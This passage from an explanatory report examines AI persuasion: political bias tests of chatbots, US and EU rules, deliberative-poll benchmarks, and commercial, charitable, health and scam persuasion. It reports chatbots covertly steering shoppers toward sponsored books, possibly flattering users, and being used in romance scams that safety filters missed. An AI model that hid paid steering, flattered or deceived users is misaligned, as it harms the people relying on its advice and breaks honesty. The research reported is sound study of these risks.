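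Röttger and colleagues compared the models with voters on 20 issues, using votes cast by visitors to a political quiz website. They scored each position as the share in favour minus the share against, so 70% in favour and 30% against gives +0.4. The models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on 17 of the 20 issues. The models' average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. On the death penalty, Democrats were almost evenly divided (−0.04), while the models were clearly opposed (about −0.5).

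The website's visitors are volunteers, and 20 issues may not represent American politics. The cause of the models' stances is also unclear, since a model might support same-sex marriage because its developer trained it to be kind and fair. For public opinion, it matters more that models from different companies had nearly identical stances on almost every issue. The main exceptions concerned Chinese politics, where a Chinese model differed from the rest. If similar leanings persist in current products, people will not avoid them by switching assistants.

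#### The developers' own tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, worded from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 scores every answer from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason.

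The two GPT-5 models that OpenAI tested in October 2025 scored about 30% lower for bias than its earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero. Neutral questions produced little bias, and charged ones produced a moderate amount. Charged liberal questions biased the answers more than charged conservative ones did, but some of that difference may come from the wording, because the questions are not exact mirror images. On immigration, the liberal question asks why the country funds "racist border militarization", while the conservative one asks why it doesn't use the military to make the borders safer.

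OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. This figure is a poor measure of bias in political answers, because most people use ChatGPT for other things. If one answer in a thousand concerned politics, up to 10% of political answers could show signs of bias under the same estimate. The test also leaves out answers that draw on web searches, which voters often get when they ask about candidates.

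Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests equal treatment more directly. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as one request to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy and another to argue for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers in each pair were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. The evaluation also measured how often answers acknowledged opposing views and how often models refused.

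| Model, November 2025 | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic treats the top four as practically equal. It used its own model, Claude, to grade the answers, which is an obvious weakness, but that grader ranked two competitors above Claude. When GPT-5 graded a subsample, its scores for the models correlated at 0.86 with the Claude grader's. The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes judged a pair of answers even-handed when one sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

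The models also ran under different conditions, with Claude, Grok and Llama given their usual hidden instructions and GPT-5 and Gemini given none. Anthropic has found that such instructions can make an appreciable difference. An even-handedness score doesn't show which party a model favors. If Claude Opus 4.1 failed on about 70 pairs, it matters a great deal whether the weaker answers were split between the parties or all went to one. The test covers only single answers about American politics, so it would miss a slant that develops over a long conversation.

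These scores describe models from 2025, and both companies have released newer ones since. The scores also can't show which model is most neutral, because the tests define neutrality differently. Anthropic counts mentioning the other side in a persuasive essay as a sign of balance. Röttger and colleagues count it as a mild distortion if the user asked for a one-sided text. By their standard, a user who asks for a speech against the bus lane should get one without a paragraph in favour of the lane.

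Another approach is to ask users. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which users overwhelmingly perceived some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral, and users trusted those answers more. Perceptions are useful evidence about trust, but an answer can seem biased because it contradicts a reader's false belief.

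### The US order on federal AI

The American government requires the language models it buys to be neutral. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), in July 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) told agencies how to carry it out. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending.

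The order has two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to put accuracy and objectivity first and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". It also bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The rule about encoding mainly concerns intent. A developer that deliberately trained its model to favour one party and hid this would break the rule, but a lean picked up from training data might not, even if it influenced more voters. Disclosure is a defence, as in the paper's idea of output transparency. The order covers only what agencies buy, so it does not apply to the version of ChatGPT that voters use at home. A law that imposed the same standard on private chatbots would face constitutional limits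 on viewpoint-based rules.

Vought required agencies to write the principles into new contracts and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. Agencies must also give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles. If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. Vought encouraged agencies to apply the guidance to national security systems but did not require it. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

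As evidence of neutrality, suppliers must provide at least an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, instructions for users and a way to send feedback. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, including tests with paired political prompts, but they do not have to. The guidance sets no minimum score for models.

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticises it for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and asking agencies to change existing contracts only where practicable. She also objects that the government has kept expanding its use of Grok, although a coalition including her own organisation had reported conspiratorial content and Holocaust denial talking points in its answers. This objection is serious because an administration that acted on complaints about left-wing answers but ignored complaints about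 right-wing ones would itself fail the standard of equal treatment.

Agencies have since turned the principles into contract terms. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on them in May. The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the government, proposed strict wording in March. According to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms*, the draft made contractors responsible for objective answers and for not intentionally encoding partisan judgements.

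The version that became mandatory on 19 October is softer. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* reports that contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says could mean very different things to different people. The Pentagon's guidance, issued the same month, gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an answer that may break the rules, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. None of these documents settles what agencies should do when an accurate answer favours one side.

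### Deliberative polls as a standard of fair process

People who cannot agree on the right answer may still agree on a fair way to reach one. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if it had time and good information. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issue in small groups, question competing experts, then answer the survey again.

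*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses these polls to judge the influence of chatbots. It takes 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. About half concern how chatbots should behave, and the rest cover voting reform, climate and energy, taxes and benefits. For each proposal, the polls show how far average opinion moved after deliberation.

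The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. Nobody told the models to persuade. The discussions lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people who had them said their views had changed.

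Opinion tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls. The association was statistically significant both for the proposals about chatbots (p = 0.01) and for the other proposals (p = 0.02), and it held within political parties. It did not appear among people who had talked about travel, but that group was only a third as large, so a real association would have been harder to detect.

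Differences between the models were small and not statistically significant, even though participants liked some models much more than others. But with six models and 12 topics, only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the study could easily have missed a model with an unusual slant on one topic.

The chatbots did not bring people's opinions closer together as the polls had. On a scale from 0 to 10, deliberation had reduced the average distance between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, but the chatbot conversations left it practically unchanged (+0.03). The overall spread of opinion had shrunk by 0.13 points in the polls. It grew by about 0.1 points after the chatbot conversations, though this growth was not clearly larger than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which a stranger from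 the other party is less likely to do, but they did not test this explanation.

The overall correlation between the models' effects on opinion and those of the deliberative poll has been interpreted as a sign that the models' influence is broadly desirable. It is limited evidence for that, because a correlation compares only the pattern of the shifts. If deliberation moved opinion by +1.0, +0.2 and −0.6 points on three proposals that the left supports, a chatbot's shifts of +1.5, +0.7 and −0.1 would correlate perfectly with the poll, even though the chatbot moved people half a point further left than deliberation did on every proposal.

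Even if a chatbot shifted opinions exactly as a deliberative poll did, it might have done so unfairly, by inventing statistics or flattering people. A deliberative poll is valuable because participants hear from people who disagree with them and can question experts on both sides. A chatbot conversation may include neither. Hewitt and colleagues accept that the shifts may have different causes, and they warn developers against training models to match the polls. Such training would teach a model which opinions to lead people towards without ensuring that it used fair means.

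The polls are also an imperfect standard. Someone has to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and opinions from 2019 may be out of date. A chatbot might do better than a poll by supplying an important fact that the briefing left out. If that fact moved people in the opposite direction from the poll, the shift would count in the chatbot's favour.

A test of fair process would therefore have to examine the conversations themselves. Researchers could ask supporters of each side to check whether the chatbot had presented their best arguments accurately, and then test whether users could explain the case against their own view. They could also add one feature of deliberation at a time, such as a reply from a real opponent, and see whether the parties move closer together.

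## Persuasion that does not concern viewpoints

A fair process matters for a bus lane because the whole town has to live with the result, but a resident who buys a mattress is choosing only for herself. Much everyday persuasion is similar, and doesn't require anyone to take a side on a publicly contested question. Shops want customers, charities want donors, doctors want patients to take their tablets, and fraudsters want bank transfers.

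*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites estimates that 30% to 45% of American consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products.

### What takes the place of neutrality

Neutrality between viewpoints does not apply to this kind of persuasion. A fundraiser doesn't have to give equal time to the case against donating, and a nurse who recommends a vaccine doesn't have to argue the other side. Mattress brands may want a shopping assistant to treat them alike, but its duty is to the customer who relies on its comparison. It should recommend the mattress that suits her, even if that means praising one brand over another.

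The main test is therefore whether the advice serves her interests, though it also matters whether its claims are true and whether she knows who is paying for it. Interests must include a person's aims, because a donor gives money away on purpose. A donation serves her interests if it does what she wanted.

Non-coercion applies here as it does to persuasion about viewpoints. A companion chatbot that hinted it would turn cold unless its user bought a subscription would violate this requirement just as much as one that used the same threat to influence his vote.

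| | Political persuasion | Purchases, donations and health decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality between viewpoints | Applies in one version or another, at least to general assistants and public bodies | Has nothing to apply to |
| The person's own interests | Hard to use, because voters disagree about what is good for them and often vote for other people's sake | The main test |
| Truthful claims | Required, but much of the dispute is about values | Required, and usually possible to check |
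| Disclosure of who pays | Shows voters which side a message comes from | Shows whether the adviser gains from the advice |
| Non-coercion | Applies | Applies |
| Signs of harm | Disputed, because each side fears a different result | Lost money, regret, returned goods, illness |

### Purchases

Salvi and colleagues asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to shop in a real catalogue of Kindle titles for one book to receive afterwards. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people unaffected by promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

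Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any steering and which books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no steering scored zero.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
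| Chatbot that showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself, and the 4.4-point gap could be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade people made a very large difference. Telling people about the sponsorship reduced the effect by only 5.7 points, which could also be due to chance. Disclosure is therefore a weak protection, even though people are entitled to it. Hiding the persuasion made the chatbot less effective, but it still sold many more sponsored books than the neutral chatbot.

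The experiment also included a measure of regret. Participants could keep their book or exchange it for $1, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no clear difference between the groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and 1.2 points with the search page. If 35% kept their book at first, a 5-point fall means about one in seven of those participants changed their mind.

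Salvi and colleagues conclude that people largely stood by their choices. That is true of this experiment, but real customers could end up much worse off. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so these were on average as good as the others, and steering readers towards them did little harm. A real shop would promote whatever earned it the most. The stakes were also very low, since nearly everyone in a pilot study had preferred $2 to the book.

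### Donations

The best evidence on charitable giving comes from the last of the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. They chose a cause that suited the human persuaders, Save the Children, for which the British fundraising firm AppcoUK had raised £824,297 between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen AppcoUK canvassers competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers told to use concrete facts about what a donation achieves. After a typed conversation of about ten minutes, each participant decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

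Compared with a control group that chatted about something else, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21p per person, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 points. The uncertainty ranges are wide (16.6 to 26.0 for the AI and 1.5 to 11.6 for the canvassers), but they do not overlap. The share of people who gave was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and the AI's donors gave about 13p more.

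Neither effect was detectable in the follow-up four and a half months later, so the AI seems to have persuaded people to give once without making them more generous in the long run. A charity that depends on monthly payments would need to know whether donors cancel, which we can't learn from a one-off £1 bonus.

### Changing minds and changing behaviour

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether what changes attitudes most also changes behaviour most. The study used 14,779 British adults and ten real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. Most of the petitions were political, but the comparison between attitudes and actions matters just as much to a shop or a charity.

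Talking to an AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions of the AI that most increased support for a petition were not generally the ones that got the most people to sign it. The correlation between the effects on support and on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second experiment. Neither correlation was clearly different from zero.

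Prompting the model to provide facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures, although it still added 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies added 23.7. People who felt they had learned more also changed their attitudes more, but they were no more likely to sign.

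These correlations are less conclusive than they look, because a real relationship could be hard to detect. All eight strategies raised signing by 16 to 24 points, and with about 1,000 people per strategy, some of the variation within that narrow range is sampling error. The result is still a good reason not to choose a sales or fundraising chatbot by its scores on an attitude scale.

### Health decisions

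A vaccination trial in China found an even clearer gap between attitudes and behaviour. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 180 middle school classes to a chatbot group or to the usual local vaccine promotion. HPV causes almost all cervical cancer. In most of China, parents must pay for the vaccine themselves, at $48 or more per dose.

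After two weeks, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had vaccinated their daughter or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% in the other group. That is roughly one extra vaccination or booking for every 19 parents. Parents in the chatbot group were also more likely to have consulted a health professional about the vaccine (49.1% compared with 17.6%).

If the researchers had measured only attitudes, they would probably have concluded that the chatbot had failed. The share of parents willing to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups, from 74% to 71% with the chatbot and from 72% to 68% without it. The groups did not differ significantly in willingness or in confidence in the vaccine. Most parents had been willing from the start but had not acted on it. The chatbot may have helped them act by answering practical questions about eligibility, cost and appointments.

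Some of the effect may be due to the reminder, because the control group had no other chatbot to talk to. Of the 92 parents who acted, 75 had only booked an appointment, and some may not have kept theirs. About a fifth of the parents in the trial dropped out.

### Scams

In romance-baiting scams, criminals spend weeks befriending or courting someone online, then talk them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations, many of them trafficking victims whom the gangs had forced to take part. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff made first contact or built trust, mostly from scripts. Language models could do much of this work, and the interviews suggest that the gangs already use them widely.

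The researchers then tested the trust-building stage. They told 22 volunteers that they would text two people for a week, but one was an AI. The volunteers trusted the AI more and complied with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% of the human's. If each volunteer received one request from each partner, about 10 complied with the AI and 4 with the human. The sample is far too small to give a reliable rate, and the experiment stopped before the stage where a scammer would ask for an investment.

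Three commercial safety filters detected none of the romance-baiting conversations. A friendly message about someone's day is harmless in itself, and the fraud becomes visible only over weeks. A scam fails every test in the right-hand column of the table on standards and would count as wrongful under nearly every account of manipulation, so the only difficulty is detecting it.

### Regret, returns and welfare

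When persuasion does not concern viewpoints, researchers can measure what happened to the person afterwards. An attitude scale can measure whether a customer likes a mattress more after talking to a chatbot, but not whether the mattress suits her back.

Returns are the easiest measure for a shop to collect, but the overall return rate can understate how many returns accompany the extra sales from persuasion. Suppose a shop randomly assigns 1,000 visitors to a neutral chatbot and 1,000 to a persuasive one. The neutral chatbot sells 100 mattresses, of which customers return 10. The persuasive one sells 160, of which customers return 34. The return rate is 10% for the neutral chatbot and about 21% for the persuasive one, but the persuasive chatbot's 24 extra returns are equal to 40% of its 60 extra sales.

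Regret and returns both miss losses that the customer never discovers. A fuller measure compares what she got with what she would have bought otherwise:

*net benefit = (V₁ − P₁) − (V₀ − P₀)*

Here V₁ is what the mattress is worth to her once she has used it, and P₁ is what she paid. V₀ and P₀ are the same quantities for the mattress she would have bought without the persuasion. Suppose the chatbot sells her a £700 mattress that is worth £750 to her, when she would otherwise have bought a £500 one worth £650. Her net benefit is £50 − £150, a loss of £100. She sleeps well, keeps the mattress, and would tell a survey that she was satisfied.

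Nobody can observe what one customer would have bought without the persuasion, but a randomised control group shows what similar customers buy on average without it. Measuring what a purchase is worth to people is harder. Researchers could use returns after fees for a financial product and compare patients' health for a medicine.

Academic experiments rarely measure whether advice turned out well for the people who followed it, partly because researchers should not cause real losses. In the finance experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one after a model had argued for one of them. They could then stake a bonus on their plan. Because the funds were invented, the experiments could test whether people would stake money on the advice, but not whether the advice was good. Companies already have refund and cancellation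 records, which outsiders lack.

### Why the law restricts it more readily

Democracies regulate product advertising far more strictly than political advertising, largely because a rule against false claims about mattresses doesn't require a government to favour one side of a public dispute.

In the United States, the Supreme Court gives commercial speech less protection than political speech. It has reasoned that sellers can check what they say about their own products, and that the profit motive will keep them advertising even under strict rules. Its usual test comes from *Central Hudson* (1980), a case about New York's ban on electricity companies promoting the use of electricity. Under this test, the government may ban advertisements that are misleading or concern unlawful activity. To restrict any other advertisement, it needs a substantial interest, and the rule must directly advance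 that interest without restricting more speech than necessary. New York lost because its ban covered even advertisements for electrical products that would save energy.

A state ban on paid recommendations that a chatbot presents as its own impartial advice would probably survive a court challenge, because hiding the payment misleads customers. A ban on all AI shopping assistants would probably fail, because a narrower rule could protect customers. Given the results for e-books, a state could not rely on labels to reduce persuasion much. It could better defend a label requirement by arguing that customers should know who pays, and American courts are generally more lenient towards rules that require businesses to disclose plain facts.

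The Federal Trade Commission enforces the main American law against deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably, on a point that matters to their decision. The commission does not have to prove that the seller meant to deceive. It has no such power over a campaign's claims about rents. The Yes campaign's chatbot made six false claims out of 37. If it had been selling mattresses, one false claim about an important feature could have been enough for a case against its operator.

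The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) similarly covers what businesses do to consumers. It prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to lead an average consumer to a decision she would not otherwise have made, and it gives extra protection to vulnerable groups. It also bans some practices in all circumstances, including paid promotion presented as editorial content. A chatbot that secretly favoured sponsors would probably break these rules, although they were written with newspapers and magazines in mind.

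These legal categories don't quite match persuasion that does not concern viewpoints. In the United States, an appeal for charity has the same strong protection as political speech because the Supreme Court considers it closely tied to the charity's ideas and causes. States can still prosecute fundraisers who lie about where the money goes.

### Advertising inside ChatGPT

In May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising in AI "uniquely unsettling" and a last resort, according to Hindustan Times' *Last resort to reality*. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By October it had introduced a more visual format, and ChatGPT was reaching 1.2 billion people a week, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). Only users of the free version and the cheap Go plan may see advertisements.

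*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that interprets what the user wants over several messages and runs an auction among advertisers. According to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026), the choice of ad depends on the current topic, the user's rough location and device type. If users opt in to personalised ads, OpenAI can also draw on their other activity in ChatGPT. Advertisers see total views and clicks, but not conversations.

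OpenAI labels the advertisements, keeps them separate from ChatGPT's replies and says that they do not influence its answers. The last claim matters because, in the e-book experiment, a chatbot sold hardly more sponsored books than a search page did when it only showed them first, but more than twice as many when it argued for them. Hindustan Times noted in January that nobody had independently verified OpenAI's claims. Outsiders could test whether advertising influences the answers by asking ChatGPT a fixed set of shopping questions every week and recording how often it recommends each brand. If a brand appeared more often after it began to advertise, while similar brands that didn't advertise stayed level, that would suggest the advertising had influenced the answers.

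Advertising could also change conversations without changing any recommendation. Erikson points out that it gives companies a reason to steer users towards subjects where a relevant advertisement can appear. AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were* quotes a former OpenAI researcher who resigned over the plan. She argued that people tell ChatGPT about things like their medical fears, which creates a potential for manipulation that nobody yet has the tools to understand.

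OpenAI's *Ad policies* (20 November 2026 version) address part of this concern. They keep advertisements out of conversations about a user's sensitive health condition, grief, loneliness, serious money trouble or emotional dependence on ChatGPT. They also ban advertisements for alcohol, gambling and dating apps, among other things. Approved companies in the United States can advertise some health and financial products, such as dietary supplements and personal loans.

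OpenAI's rules for advertisements in ChatGPT have changed quickly. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in April OpenAI ended its default block on advertisements near medical, legal and financial advice. Its August rules still prohibited advertisements for legal services, but the November version lets licensed American lawyers advertise.

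The same article describes a test by SE Ranking, which sells a service that tracks these advertisements. In July it sent ChatGPT 50,006 commercial prompts and got an advertisement with 26% of them. The rate for healthcare prompts was 29%. These prompts were not personal conversations about health, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI broke its rules. About 14% of the advertisements matched their prompt no better than a random one, so the targeting was imperfect.

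### Borderline cases

Some persuasion looks commercial or medical but has a political aim, so a rule that treats political persuasion differently needs a way to identify it. Sorting by speaker doesn't work, because the same oil company can sell petrol and oppose a carbon tax. Sorting by topic doesn't work well either, because if neutrality applied to every subject that a party had taken up, a politician could force every doctor to present both sides of a treatment just by attacking it.

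Under a better test, neutrality does not apply when two conditions hold: people on both sides of the public dispute could do what the message asks without working against their own side, and the persuader does not choose the audience by its politics. A "side" here is a position on what the law should be, what should be allowed or who should govern.

| Message | Could both sides comply? | Is the audience independent of politics? | Does neutrality apply? |
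|---|---|---|---|
| An oil company opposes a carbon tax | No | Either way | Yes |
| A clinic urges parents to vaccinate their daughters | Yes | Yes | No |
| A group urges parents to support compulsory vaccination | No | Either way | Yes |
| A reminder to vote goes to everyone | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same reminder goes only to one party's supporters | Yes | No | Yes |
| A chatbot corrects any false conspiracy belief | Yes | Yes | No |
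| A chatbot corrects only one party's conspiracy beliefs | Yes | No | Yes |

The Supreme Court made a similar distinction for companies in 1980. On the day it decided *Central Hudson*, it also gave the full protection of political speech to leaflets in favour of nuclear power that another New York utility, Consolidated Edison, had enclosed with its bills. Both companies sold electricity. The test is less helpful when an oil company only advertises how much it spends on wind farms. The company requests nothing in the advertisement, and may be trying to sell petrol, prevent a tax or both. It should at least have to meet the commercial standard of truthfulness.

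Vaccination became a partisan matter in the United States during the COVID-19 pandemic, when Republicans were less likely than Democrats to get the vaccine. Someone who opposes compulsory vaccination can still get vaccinated without giving up that position, so a chatbot that recommends the vaccine doesn't have to argue the opposite case as well, though it must be accurate about side effects. If it contacts everyone who is unvaccinated, most of them may be Republicans, but it has chosen them by medical need. Some people will reject this reasoning because they refuse the vaccine as a political statement. If their objection made the recommendation political under this test, every doctor's advice would have to count as political too.

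A reminder to vote is harmless civic advice when everyone gets it, but it helps one party if only that party's supporters get it. AI may be particularly good at turnout drives aimed at supporters. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the effects on behaviour were mostly among people who already supported the cause, while the effects on attitudes were mostly among people who did not.

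Persuasion about conspiracy beliefs can't be judged by the persuader's method. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one study in which conversations with AI durably reduced such beliefs and another in which AI persuaded people to adopt them. The two cases differ in whether the claims are true. A person who stops believing that the Moon landings were faked can keep all of his political opinions, and someone who accepts that fraud did not decide an election can still prefer the candidate who lost. A chatbot that corrects every false belief by the same standard may correct one party's supporters more often, even though it treats both parties' supporters the same way.

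OpenAI's advertising rules sort most of these cases by topic. They ban advertisements about climate policy and other public policy, as the test would suggest for the carbon tax. But they also ban any encouragement to vote, even if everyone sees it, and all advertisements from government bodies, including public health announcements. Approved American advertisers, though, may run disease awareness campaigns "without policy advocacy". A private company could therefore get permission to warn ChatGPT users about a disease when the health ministry could not. A broad ban is easier to enforce than a test that requires finding out who received a message and why. It does little harm in advertising, because a missing advertisement leaves users no worse informed. It would be a bad rule for ChatGPT's own answers, because people need to be able to ask how to vote or whether a vaccine is safe.

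In one experiment, AI asked people to donate to Save the Children, and in another, to sign the charity's petition against the two-child limit, a British restriction on welfare payments to larger families. Someone who supports the limit could donate to feed children, but signing the petition would work against their own position. However, the charity also campaigns, so part of an unrestricted donation could pay for future petitions. A fundraising chatbot should tell such a donor this if they ask, and probably even if they don't.

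## What the law allows and forbids

OpenAI could ban political advertisements from ChatGPT without anyone's permission, but a government needs legal power to restrict AI persuasion. The European Union regulates AI systems and paid political advertising directly. In the United States, the First Amendment protects speech from government restriction, which prevents many such rules when they concern politics.

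### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned certain uses of AI since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of vulnerable people. A company that breaks either rule risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* favour a narrow reading, partly because the fines are high. The guidelines are not binding, but national authorities will probably follow them.

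Article 5(1)(a) applies only if an AI system uses a certain kind of technique, the technique distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The Yes campaign's chatbot, which openly argued for a rent cap and made 37 claims, six of them false, shows how hard it is to meet all three conditions.

The ban covers only techniques that are subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. No human has to intend the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully", because the ban also covers systems that learned such techniques in training. Open advocacy with accurate information counts as lawful persuasion. The six false claims are more of a problem for the campaign. Under the guidelines, a chatbot that makes things up by accident may fall outside the ban if its provider has warned users and built in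 safeguards, but not if the chatbot is meant for a sensitive context such as an election.

The distortion also has to be substantial and lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Despite the false claims, a voter may well be better informed after the conversation than before. An authority would only have to show that the technique is likely to affect an average person in the audience, without finding individual voters who had changed their vote. Even that could be difficult, since conversations had only a small effect on people's choice of candidate in the American part of the election study by Lin and colleagues.

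Political persuasion will fail to meet the ban's condition of significant harm more often than any other. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. Harm to society can add to these, but the effects on individuals must always be material and significant. A woman who votes for a rent cap after talking to the chatbot suffers no injury and may not lose any money. An authority could treat her changed vote as the harm, but only by deciding that she had voted the wrong way, which would violate viewpoint neutrality. It could instead treat the loss of an informed choice as the harm, but the ban already requires that loss separately, so the harm condition would be redundant.

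Political manipulation can still fall under the ban if it leads to violence or fraud. A chatbot that imitated a candidate's voice and persuaded supporters to hand over their savings would probably meet every condition.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and that distort behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. It doesn't require a manipulative technique or an impaired decision. In one of the Commission's examples, a chatbot uses migrants' discontent to push them towards extremist views, including violence. Loneliness does not count as such a vulnerability, because anyone can be lonely. A campaign bot that frightened pensioners about their pensions would exploit their age, but if they only voted differently as a result, it would again be hard to show significant harm. No published decision seems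 to apply either ban to political persuasion.

### Political advertising in the EU

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which took effect on 10 October 2025, requires each paid advertisement to carry a label stating its sponsor, the vote or law it concerns, and any use of targeting. Sponsors from outside the EU may not pay for advertisements in the three months before an election or referendum. These rules apply without proof of harm. They do not regulate the content of advertisements, according to the European Commission's *New EU rules on political advertising come into effect* (2025). People who express their own political views are exempt.

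The definition covers messages from political actors and any message "liable and designed" to influence a vote or a piece of legislation. But Calabrese (2026), in *EU Regulation on Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising*, points out that only the rules on targeting apply to what an organisation does in-house. A party that builds its own chatbot and puts it on its own website would therefore not have to label it as political advertising. Even an "independent voter guide" that secretly worked for the Yes campaign might escape the label if the campaign's own staff ran it. If the campaign paid an agency to build the guide, the labelling rule would probably apply, although it is unclear whether a "message" includes replies that a model composes during a conversation.

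The rules on targeting are stricter. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, advertisers may use personal data to target people online only if they collected it from those people and got their separate, explicit consent to use it for political advertising. They may not build profiles from sensitive data such as political opinions. They must also disclose whether AI helped choose who saw the advertisement. These rules protect privacy, but they will probably do little to make AI less persuasive, because personal data has added little to its persuasive effect in experiments.

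So far, the regulation has probably had its largest effect by leading Google and Meta to stop carrying political advertisements in the EU rather than comply. TikTok and LinkedIn don't allow them either. Calabrese reports that Meta's ban also covers "social issue" advertisements, some of which the regulation may not cover. Charities have found that they may write "donate to organisation X" but not "support our work on climate change". The companies also closed their archives of political advertisements, which researchers had used to monitor campaigns.

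A European campaign can therefore no longer advertise a political chatbot on Meta the way Chen and colleagues did. This greatly reduces the reach of campaigns that are open about who they are, but it does not affect fake accounts that post without paid promotion, or general assistants.

### Duties for AI systems and their developers

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required chatbots to disclose that they are AI, unless this is obvious. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* explains that the notice must appear by the first interaction, and that calling the chatbot an "assistant" isn't enough. The duty also covers bots that reply to people in social media comments, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?*.

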